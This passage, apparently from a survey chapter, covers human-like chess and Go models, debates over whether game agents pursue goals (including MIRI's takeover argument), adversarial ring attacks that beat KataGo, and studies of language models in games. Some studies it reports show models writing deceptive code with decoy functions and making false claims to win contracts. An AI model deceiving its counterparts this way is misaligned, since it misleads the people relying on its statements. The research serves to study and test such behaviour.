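Separate networks can make inconsistent predictions about how people improve. One Maia may predict that players rated 1300 find the right move, the next that players rated 1400 miss it, and the next that players rated 1500 find it again. Maia-2 replaces the nine networks with one, which takes both players' ratings as inputs. As the player's rating rises, Maia-2 gives the correct move a steadily higher probability in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Including the opponent's rating also lets the model account for any tendency to play more cautiously or more boldly against someone stronger.

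Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 only the current position because they thought earlier moves have little effect on what a person plays next. Later results contradict this. Allie, a 2025 model, takes the whole sequence of moves as input and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3, which receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one. They found that this history raised accuracy substantially, but that extending it to 31 positions brought no significant further gain.

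Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from fast games played in 2022. They left out openings, which are easy to memorise, and moves players made when short of time.

| Model | Adjustable numbers in the network | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
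| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, but Maia-3 can take any rating. It does this by blending two learned descriptions of a player, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. For a rating of 1500, the first gets a weight of 70% and the second 30%. Maia-3 improved on earlier models most for strong players.

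### Accuracy is not strength

No model could match every move, because people of the same rating choose differently. Suppose that in some position 55% of 1200-rated players make a sound move, 30% make a slightly worse one and 15% blunder. A model that predicts these shares exactly scores highest on the accuracy test by always choosing the sound move, which matches 55% of players. But an agent that always plays the most popular move will never blunder here, so it is stronger than the players it imitates.

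The agent could instead choose at random according to the three shares. It would then copy the group more faithfully, blundering exactly as often as people do, but its accuracy would fall to 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15², or about 42%.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest version of Maia, when its choices have little randomness, appears to outplay the people it imitates, because individual players' mistakes average out. Yet the versions improve much less from one rating band to the next than the players do, and the 1900 version falls hundreds of Elo short of its target in all but the fastest games, because Maia does not calculate ahead as those players do. Maia's range of strength is therefore narrower than that of the players it represents, even though each version predicts moves best near its target rating.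 For the same reason, an accuracy of 57.1% does not show that Maia-3 would earn a 1500 rating when set to 1500.

### A penalty for departing from human play

Jacob and colleagues wanted agents that are as strong as human experts and still play like them. Their method, piKL, starts from an "anchor" policy τ (tau), which a network learns by imitating people. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

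U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

Here u(π) is the expected payoff, given what the other players do, and λ is the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)) over all moves a, and it equals 0 when π and τ are the same.

For a single decision, the best policy plays each move with a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ). Suppose people choose three moves 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and those moves win 50%, 60% and 80% of games.

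| Penalty weight | Popular move | Less popular move | Rare move | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payoff term, human policy only | 70% | 25% | 5% | 54% |
| λ = 1 | 67% | 26% | 6% | 55% |
| λ = 0.1 | 29% | 29% | 42% | 65% |
| λ = 0.02 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 80% |

A large penalty keeps the agent close to human play, including its errors, while a small one lets it pursue the payoff. If people never play a move, τ(a) is 0 and the agent never plays it either, however small the penalty.

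In chess and Go, an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search behaves roughly this way. The search gives a bonus to moves that a network rates as probable, and this bonus acts as the penalty if the network has learned from human games. Jacob and colleagues added a search of 50 simulations to Maia and varied the weight of the bonus. The table shows the percentage of moves that each model matched for players in its own band.

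| Model | No search | Weight 10 | Weight 5 | Weight 2 | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

A little search improved the match with human moves, but too much made it worse. The best weight on imitating people was lower for the strongest players, which fits the idea that they plan further ahead. Most settings also made Maia 1900 stronger, and some won more than 90% of their games against the version without search while matching more human moves. The added strength should help at 1900, where Maia is too weak, but at 1100 Maia already outplays the people it imitates, so added strength would take it further from the target. Jacob and colleagues did not test this by playing the agents against rated people.

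In Diplomacy without negotiation, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than searches with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. A penalty can thus raise an agent's own payoff, because in a game with seven players an agent does better if it expects the others to play as people do and plays in a way that fits with them.

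### Aiming a search at a level

In piKL, λ controls how closely the agent follows people, but the designer still has to find out which λ gives which strength. Chen and colleagues put the target level into the search directly. They first trained a network to give each move a strength score, β. It learned from moves by players of known rank, and the training pushed the average score of each rank above those of all weaker ranks. If two ranks have average scores β₁ and β₂, the model takes the first to be stronger with probability

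e^β₁ / (e^β₁ + e^β₂).

During a game, the search prefers moves whose scores, averaged over the positions that follow, are close to the target rank's. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × (P − c₁δ) × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of visits to the move. The new term, δ, is the distance between the move's score and the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer sets c and c₁. A move loses priority if it is too strong or too weak for the target rank.

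Chen and colleagues tested eight chess levels by playing each against the version aimed at ratings of 1600–1799. The middle column lists the expected scores, calculated with the Elo formula from the gap between the human bands.

| Target rating | Expected score from the Elo formula | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2400–2599 | 99% | 84.8% |
| 2200–2399 | 97% | 76.2% |
| 2000–2199 | 91% | 74.2% |
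| 1800–1999 | 76% | 63.6% |
| 1600–1799 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1400–1599 | 24% | 38.4% |
| 1200–1399 | 9% | 24.4% |
| 1000–1199 | 3% | 17.2% |

The levels come in the right order of strength, but they are too close together. If the win rates count a draw as half a win, the eight levels span about 570 Elo points, while the human bands span 1,400. The opponents were all versions of the same program, so the results don't show which level, if any, matches its human band in strength.

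The program matched 51.33% of human moves in Go and 47.25% in chess, about one percentage point more than an ordinary search did in each game. It played much more like a human than the version with random errors, which Chen and colleagues had tuned to the same strengths in Go.

Chen and colleagues first trained the scoring network only on moves from human games. The search kept reaching moves that people hardly ever play, and the network scored these unreliably, so they added random moves to the training data as examples of the weakest rank. Without the random moves, the program matched human moves in Go more often (52.87%), but it won at most 6% of its games against the corrected program's 5-dan version, whatever level it was set to play at.

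A program can also use the strength score to choose which level to play at. Given 15 games by players of an unknown rank, the network picked the right one of 11 Go ranks more than 80% of the time. An older method reached 49% with 100 games. Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025) combined such scores with the predictions of networks that imitate different levels in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*. Their accuracy was 80% with ten Go games and 92% with 20, compared with 71% and 84% for the previous best method. Given a record of a newcomer's earlier games, a program could use this estimate to play at a suitable level from the first move.

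### Opponents and partners built on an imitation

An imitation of the player can also serve as a training opponent. *Personalized Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Fuchs, Gieseke and Dockhorn, 2024) combines two learning agents in the fighting game FightingICE. One learns to copy the player's actions during play. The other trains against this copy in the background and regularly replaces the player's opponent. It is rewarded for reducing the copy's health and penalized for losing its own. As the player improves, the copy should too, and the second agent must then become stronger to beat it.

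The second agent's objective does not keep the fight close, however. The agent learns a best response to the player, which may win every time if the player has an obvious weakness. Frequently replacing the agent limits its strength, because each new one has had little time to train.

The imitation predicted 82–87% of the player's actions, but this was measured on the same data it had learned from. Five people played three games against the new opponent and three against a Monte Carlo tree search. On average, they rated the new opponent 7.0 out of 10 and the tree search 6.6. The ratings varied by about a point, so a test this small can't establish that players prefer the new opponent.

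A model of a weaker player also helps a program that has that player as a teammate. Suppose a strong chess program and a club player share one side and take turns to move. The program can choose a sharp move, which wins 90% of the time if its partner finds the only good follow-up and 20% otherwise. It can also choose a simple move, which wins 70% of the time after a good follow-up and 60% after a poor one. A program that models its partner as a perfect player chooses the sharp move. But if the partner would find a good follow-up 30% of the time after the sharp move and 80% of the time after the simple one, the sharp move wins 41% of games and the simple move 68%. The sharp move is better only if the partner would find its follow-up more than 69% of the time.

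In a 2024 paper on chess, Hamade and colleagues called an agent that allows for this "skill-compatible". Monroe and colleagues note that they drew on models of human play such as Maia. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) builds a partner in two steps. It first uses piKL to simulate people of different skill, with larger penalty weights for weaker players. It then trains an agent to play as well as possible with these simulated people, again penalising departures from human play so that it keeps to conventions its partners will recognise.

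### What a low rating changes inside Maia-2

When Maia-2 predicts a beginner's blunder, its network may have failed to detect the threat, or may have detected it without this affecting the predicted move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Playing Dumb*, using more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict 172 facts about a position, such as whether a particular piece was under threat, from the numbers inside the network. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting.

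Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, separately for 71 of the concepts. This layer turns the network's internal numbers into a choice of move. With the rating set below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on internal numbers from the highest setting. The information needed for the better move was therefore present at the low setting too.

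Each new layer helped with its own concept but generally did worse than the original on other concepts from a rating of 1200 upwards, so Maia-2 is not simply a strong player imitating a weak one. The probes also covered only facts about the current board, so the network may represent longer plans less well at low ratings. Still, Jiao and colleagues point out that Maia-2 may make the same mistake as a novice even when its network contains a fact that the novice has missed. This affects what a teacher could infer from a simulated pupil.

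## Whether an agent trained to win is trying to win

Maia-2 can blunder even when its network contains the fact that should have prevented the blunder, so a program's moves are an imperfect guide to what happens inside it. The same difficulty arises with programs trained to win. Saying that such a program is trying to win could mean that

- supposing that it aims to win is the best way to predict its legal moves,
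- it represents possible outcomes and plans its moves to reach a win, or
- it would also pursue winning by means outside the game, such as tampering with its opponent's computer.

The claims that an agent plays as if it aimed to win, that it makes plans, and that it can act outside the game each need different evidence. A printed table of the best move in every noughts-and-crosses position produces play that looks aimed at winning, but the table contains no plans and can do nothing outside the game.

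### The dispute over chess engines

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* denies that chess engines try to win. It points out that an engine receives no reward after training, does not react to an opponent's illegal moves, makes none of its own, does not bait weaker players into mistakes and does not look for more games to win.

Some of these observations are weak evidence. Shannon's program never received a reward, yet it would choose moves by calculating where they lead. Leela's odds networks do set traps for weaker players, because their developers gave them a model of such players. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network gives every illegal move a score of minus infinity before it chooses. The network therefore could not play an illegal move, whatever its aim.

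The post mainly argues that training on legal moves cannot determine what an engine would do in any other situation. "Win by any means" and "win by legal moves" lead to the same move in every chess position, so training cannot favour one over the other. The post adds that any part of the network devoted to the world beyond the board would be wasted during training.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, replied that chess engines are safe because they have few possible outputs, not because they lack goals. Leela's network scores 4,096 (64 × 64) pairs of starting and landing squares. People could list them all and confirm that none is dangerous, but nobody can check every possible output of a general system.

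The post's writer replied that the deciding factor is how narrow the training is. A language model trained to play chess has a vast number of possible outputs, but the writer expected it to become good at chess without acquiring any desire to win. Neither side supported its view with an experiment.

The post was partly a response to MIRI's essay *The Problem*. According to the MIRI researcher, who worked on the essay, its chess passage answers two common objections, that AI will never surpass people at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue a goal robustly over a long period. Chess engines beat people and steer towards a single goal over many moves. The researcher also agreed with another commenter that the passage compares how relentlessly a superintelligence would act in the real world with how relentlessly the engine Stockfish plays within the rules, and does not suggest that Stockfish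 itself could become dangerous. Chess therefore shows that a machine can pursue a goal persistently, but not how likely a more general system is to do so.

Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* similarly describes AI systems as "aiming" for certain states of the world much as a chess program aims for checkmate, through choices, calculations and plans, without human-like motives.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal". The post's writer reserves it for a simple description that predicts what a system does everywhere. Winning is not a chess engine's goal in this sense, because the engine ignores many real-world actions that would help it win. The MIRI researcher instead asks how robustly a system pursues an objective, and counts chess engines as pursuing one. Both accept that winning explains which legal moves an engine chooses. They disagree about whether we can infer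 anything from this about systems with broader training and more ways to act.

### Measuring how well an aim predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone playing a chess computer cannot follow its calculations, but can assume that it wants to win and can see the board, and so predict that it will recapture if its queen is taken. On Dennett's view, people are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

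MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They start with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and work out how players of every level of competence would behave if they cared about that value. For a single decision, such a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to

e^(β × expected value of the action).

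When β is 0, the player chooses at random. A large positive β makes it choose the best action almost every time, and a large negative β makes it choose the worst. The researchers pick the β that best predicts the real behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the average log probability that this prediction gives to the actions taken, minus the average log probability that random guessing gives to them.

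Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and heads towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese's direction a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

The same calculation works for the noughts-and-crosses position used earlier to explain minimax, in which crosses can play a, b or c. The table gives the MEG of a player who always chooses the same square, first against an opponent who replies at random and then against one who always overlooks square a but otherwise replies at random.

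| Crosses always plays | Average payoff, random opponent | MEG | Average payoff, opponent who overlooks a | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | −0.5 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |

A crosses player that always plays c is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 against the random opponent because assuming that crosses wants to win does not help predict its moves. Against the opponent who overlooks a, the same strategy gets the highest possible score. Any measurement of whether a program aims to win therefore depends on its opponent.

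Always playing b scores 1.10 in both cases because b is the worst move, and consistently losing is no more likely to be accidental than consistently winning. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that users who dislike this could give a negative score to policies that do worse than random play.

In an experiment on a small grid, they also found that the score for the true objective fell as the goal became easier to reach. When many policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal. By the same reasoning, beating a player who moves at random is weaker evidence that an engine is trying to win than beating a grandmaster.

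MEG cannot always distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of reaching a state that leads to a win. A chess player's moves affect the result only through the final position, so one of the paper's theorems implies that the player's score for some preference among final positions is at least as high as its score for winning. An engine that aims to win would look the same under MEG as one that aims for the positions that count as wins.

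MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be infeasible for large problems, and they did not apply it to chess or Go. The goal of winning would almost certainly predict a strong chess engine's moves well, but it may predict a general language model's moves less well. GPT-3.5 matched human moves more often than Maia-2 did, so "play what people play" could describe such a model better than "play to win". Measuring a language model against the text it produces would not help, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own outputs.

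*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both MEG and attempts to find goals inside a network, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The noughts-and-crosses table gives some support to this view, since the answer changes with the opponent the observer chooses. But MEG gives a definite answer once the observer has specified the opponent and the outcome of interest.

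### From "rewarded for winning" to "wants to win"

The inference from an agent's training to its wants needs several premises, and each can fail separately.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The designers rewarded the agent for winning. | They may have rewarded something else. GT Sophy got no reward for finishing first. |
| Training made the agent choose winning moves more often. | The improvement may be limited to the kinds of position that came up in training. |
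| The agent chooses these moves by representing outcomes and planning towards them. | It may have learned habits that usually win. |
| The outcome it plans for is winning. | It may plan for something that went with winning in training, such as capturing the queen. |
| It would pursue winning in new situations, by any means available. | Training on legal moves gives no information about other means. |

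Leela's policy network was trained to match how often a search had visited each move, so strictly speaking it was not trained to win. Only the part of Leela that predicts results learned from who won.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner objects to the assumption that a trained agent wants its reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include any representation of reward. For example, AlphaGo's training used the +1 for a win to adjust the network, whose only input was a description of the board. The network could therefore have learned good moves without learning to seek the +1, or even to seek a win.

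This objection is weaker against a program that searches. A chess engine that uses minimax is built to plan towards outcomes, whether or not it was ever trained. It plans for whatever outcome its evaluation function represents, which in Shannon's program was mostly material.

*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* predicts that the learned policies of future, more general systems will also come to choose actions using representations of plans, outcomes and values. Researchers can look for such representations directly in a network that plays without search.

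### Looking ahead without a search

Jenner and colleagues looked for them in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. It still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts from 900,000 chess puzzles and keeps about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network plans ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before the knight has moved.

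To test this, the researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board. They then replaced the internal numbers for one square in the original run with those from the altered run and measured how much this reduced the odds of the correct move. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square of the player's next move, such as h4 in the example, typically had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the largest effect among the other squares was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

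They also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. This connection is one number out of about 1.5 million of the same type, and in more than 10% of puzzles, setting it to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple classifier could also read the landing square of the player's next move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

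These results are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require looking ahead, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also studied only one line of play per puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers alternative lines. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

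A network can also find a winning move and not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's network would choose at each layer if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output was a different move. In 45.6% of these puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

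The tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was still planning ahead. Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97.0% of the puzzles, the part of the network that predicts the game's result rated the position after the winning move above the position after the chosen move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network generally prefers safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong here. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The adjustment also made it fail some ordinary puzzles it had solved before.

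The training objective did not cause the network's mistakes. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, the search gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so training on the puzzles would have taught the network to play that move. The full engine also finds the winning moves if it searches long enough. Leela's network thus plans towards wins, but it does not choose its moves by planning alone.

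### Beating superhuman Go programs

Attacks on Go programs provide another test, because they lead a program into positions unlike those in its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained agents to beat one opponent, a fixed copy of KataGo. While searching, these agents used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, this attacker lost all 1,000 games it played.

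A second attacker, trained against the corrected program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the corrected network playing without search.

| KataGo's search visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF.

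KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker's win rate fell to almost nothing, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, the defender and the attacker took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a Go program around a transformer, the type of network used in language models, instead of the convolutional type that KataGo uses. The table shows how newly trained ring attackers did.

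| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, KataGo of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring. It makes KataGo give away two stones, then uses the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines the convolutional and transformer designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, such a hybrid was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

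Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since different types of network share it. A program that only faces its own style of play may never learn to judge positions that it would not create.

KataGo's predictions suggest that it is trying to win even when it loses to an amateur's trick. Through most of these games it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the attacks, notes that KataGo can keep predicting a win many moves after its position has become hopeless. By the earlier test for thrown games, these losses are mistakes, since KataGo's search preferred moves that it rated as winning. Searching more also reduced its losses, as one would expect of a program trying to win with faulty estimates.

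KataGo fails because it follows a wrong estimate of who is winning, while Leela's network, in Sandmann's puzzles, estimates correctly but doesn't play the move its estimate favors.

The case is less clear for KataGo's network without search. The network predicts the winner, the opponent's next move and who will own each point on the board, so it represents outcomes. But another part of it picks the move without comparing those predictions. Its losses could come from a bad plan or from a habit that usually works, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two. They do show that its success in ordinary games cannot be used to predict whether its moves will lead to wins elsewhere.

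The same question about prediction arises for the attacker as for the noughts-and-crosses table. The attacker's moves look like attempts to win only to someone who knows that it was trained to play against KataGo. An observer who watched it play an amateur would think it was bad at Go.

### Means outside the game

A chess engine can only output legal moves, and KataGo can only place a stone or pass, so neither can pursue winning outside the game. Even the passing trick and the ring attack use only legal moves. Both sides of the forum dispute agree that these programs are safe in this respect. But because the programs could not cheat whatever their goal, their good behaviour is not evidence about what training to win would do to a system with more options.

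A general model that plays chess and can run commands on a computer could alter the file that stores the position or start a second engine to choose its moves. The rest of its training also gives it knowledge of computers, rules and cheating that a chess engine lacks. Researchers can therefore test such a model directly, although its behavior will also depend on its instructions.

### A taste for defeating others

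Some people worry that training an AI system in zero-sum games will teach it to value other people's losses. A system that cares mostly about its own success might leave others alone when they are not in its way, but one that has learned to want others to fail would have a reason to harm them even then.

In a zero-sum game, maximising one's own payoff and minimising the opponent's require the same moves and earn the same reward. A record of play therefore cannot show which goal an agent has, and MEG gives both goals the same score. Telling them apart requires a choice in which the players' payoffs do not add up to zero.

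| Option | Agent's payoff | Other player's payoff | Best for an agent that maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | Its own payoff |
| B | 2 | −1 | Its lead over the other player |
| C | 0 | −2 | The other player's loss |

Tampuu and colleagues trained Pong agents in a version of the game where scoring earned nothing. An agent trying to make its opponent lose would have kept serving and attacking, but these agents almost stopped serving. Training can therefore teach an agent to pursue its own payoff without seeking the other player's loss, provided the game rewards the two differently. But each pair of agents learned only one version of the game, so the experiment does not show how an agent trained in the zero-sum version would have played in another.

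Aggressive play is not good evidence of such a taste either. GT Sophy's early aggression helped it get ahead, and the agent drove more fairly after its designers changed its penalties and training opponents.

There is also reason to doubt that a chess or Go network could learn to want people to lose. Leela's input represents the opponent only as a set of pieces labelled as the other side's, and a network that has never received information about people has nothing from which to form a wish to harm them. This argument does not apply to a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about people before it plays any games.

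One precaution is to give each agent a small share of its opponent's reward during training, so that the game is no longer zero-sum. The agents may still play almost as competitively. In Pong, reducing the reward for scoring from 1 to 0.75 also made the game non-zero-sum, and the rallies hardly changed.

A direct test would be to train some copies of a language model on zero-sum games and others on games in which the players share some interests, then have every copy choose between A, B and C with an unfamiliar partner. If only the copies trained on zero-sum games often chose B or C, that would be evidence that the training had taught them to value something besides their own payoff.

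## Language models that are told to win

A user can ask a language model to win a game that nobody has trained it to play. The request is part of the text the model responds to and, unlike a reward in training, does not change the network, so the model has to work out what the user means.

The instruction to "win" can be ambiguous even in a simple game. Suppose that in the iterated prisoner's dilemma a player earns 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both players cooperate, 1 when both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates ties 30–30, while one who always defects finishes ahead 14–9. The defector beats its opponent, but the cooperator scores more than twice as many points. A designer writing a reward function has to choose between beating the opponent and scoring the most points before training starts,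 but someone who tells a language model to "win" may not notice that there is a choice.

An instruction to win also doesn't specify the limits of acceptable play. A chess engine can output only legal moves, and GT Sophy's designers set a penalty for each kind of collision. A model competing for a sale can write anything, including lies. Only its earlier training, in which developers try to teach models habits such as honesty, might restrain it. These habits differ between models, so two models may respond differently to the same instruction.

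### Own score, lead and time horizon

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave a model three instructions for the same games. All three told it to maximise its final score, but they differed on the means.

| Instruction | What it added |
|---|---|
| Payoff-maximising | Be efficient and strategic, and defend your score |
| Cooperative | Cooperate as much as possible; do not deceive, manipulate or harm the opponent; defend your score if necessary |
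| Deceptive | Consider misleading the opponent wherever this helps, including through the code's logic or presentation |

The model, Kimi-K2, wrote a Python program to play for it, and each program could read the other player's code. After ten rounds of the game, both sides saw the result and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. One game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given above. The other was the Coin Game, in which players collect red and blue coins on a grid. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour also deducts 2 points from the opponent.

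The instructions clearly changed the programs. In GPT-4o's classification, the cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely. These feints are weak evidence of a tendency to deceive, because the instruction had suggested them.

The scores changed less. Agents of every type generally did best against cooperative opponents, who lost a moderate number of points to the other two types. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. Payoff-maximising agents took over in the Coin Game, but in the prisoner's dilemma a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents was stable.

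One deceptive agent's program for the Coin Game shows how a model can reinterpret its objective. The model was told to maximise its own score but planned to choose the move with the largest difference between the two players' scores. Its program favoured a lead by counting 1 for a coin of its own colour and 2 for one of the opponent's, although either earns the agent one point. The plan also included a decoy function to make the program look simpler than it was, but the finished program had none.

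An instruction to maximise a score also needs a time horizon. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested Google's Gemini Pro (the model card they cite is for version 3.1) in two games that are not zero-sum. In the first, each player pays their full bid and receives a share of a resource in proportion to it. If two players each value the full resource at 2, a player who bids x against a bid of y earns 2x / (x + y) − x.

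| First player's bid | Second player's bid | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.21 |

Bids of 0.5 are the equilibrium. Both players would gain by bidding 0.1, but each could then gain more by raising its bid.

When told to maximise the payoff "for THIS round only", the agents settled at the equilibrium. When told to maximise the total over several rounds, they changed their actions slowly and cautiously, and the result depended on where they had started. In a third version, they were told that everyone would gain by lowering their bids together, and were advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. With this advice, they came close to the highest possible joint payoff.

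Yao and colleagues conclude that models tend to cooperate when told that the game has many rounds and is not zero-sum. But in the bidding game, models cooperated most clearly after an instruction gave them the cooperative strategy, so that result does not show that a model told only to maximise its own payoff will discover one.

In the second game, firms choose how much to produce, and each unit earns less as total output rises. At the equilibrium, two identical firms each produce 5 units and earn 25. By the fifth round of one run, both had cut production to 3.75, which earned them about 28 each. When the researchers made one agent's opponent overproduce, the agent raised its own output, then lowered it after the opponent cut back. The agents stopped cooperating near the end of the game.

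Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour with a weight on the other player's payoff, which rises from 0 to 1 as cooperation develops and returns to 0 in the last round. They attribute the cooperation largely to reasoning about fairness. But a selfish player who expects retaliation would also cooperate until the last round, when nobody can retaliate. In the bidding game, one agent justified its low bid in writing by noting that its own profit had risen from 0.50 to 0.566. Cooperation failed when the agents could see only the total of everyone's actions, or when the players valued the resource very differently.

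### Lying with and without permission

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varied whether an instruction permitted lying. Two agents competed for a contract that neither could fully satisfy. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder meets the budget but needs 21 days, and the other meets the deadline but charges $6,500. Each bidder knows its own limits, but the client sees only what the bidders write.

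The default instruction told the bidders to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. The other version allowed them to misrepresent their costs or abilities if this helped them win. GPT-4o played the client and counted false claims. The bidders were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The table gives the range of results for the bidder listed first in each contest.

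| | One message each, default | One message each, lying allowed | Debate, default | Debate, lying allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% | 80–92% | 86–96% |
| False claims per session | 3.0–3.6 | 3.2–3.9 | 2.9–3.7 | 3.9–4.4 |
| Win rate | 2–10% | 0–12% | 16–80% | 6–66% |

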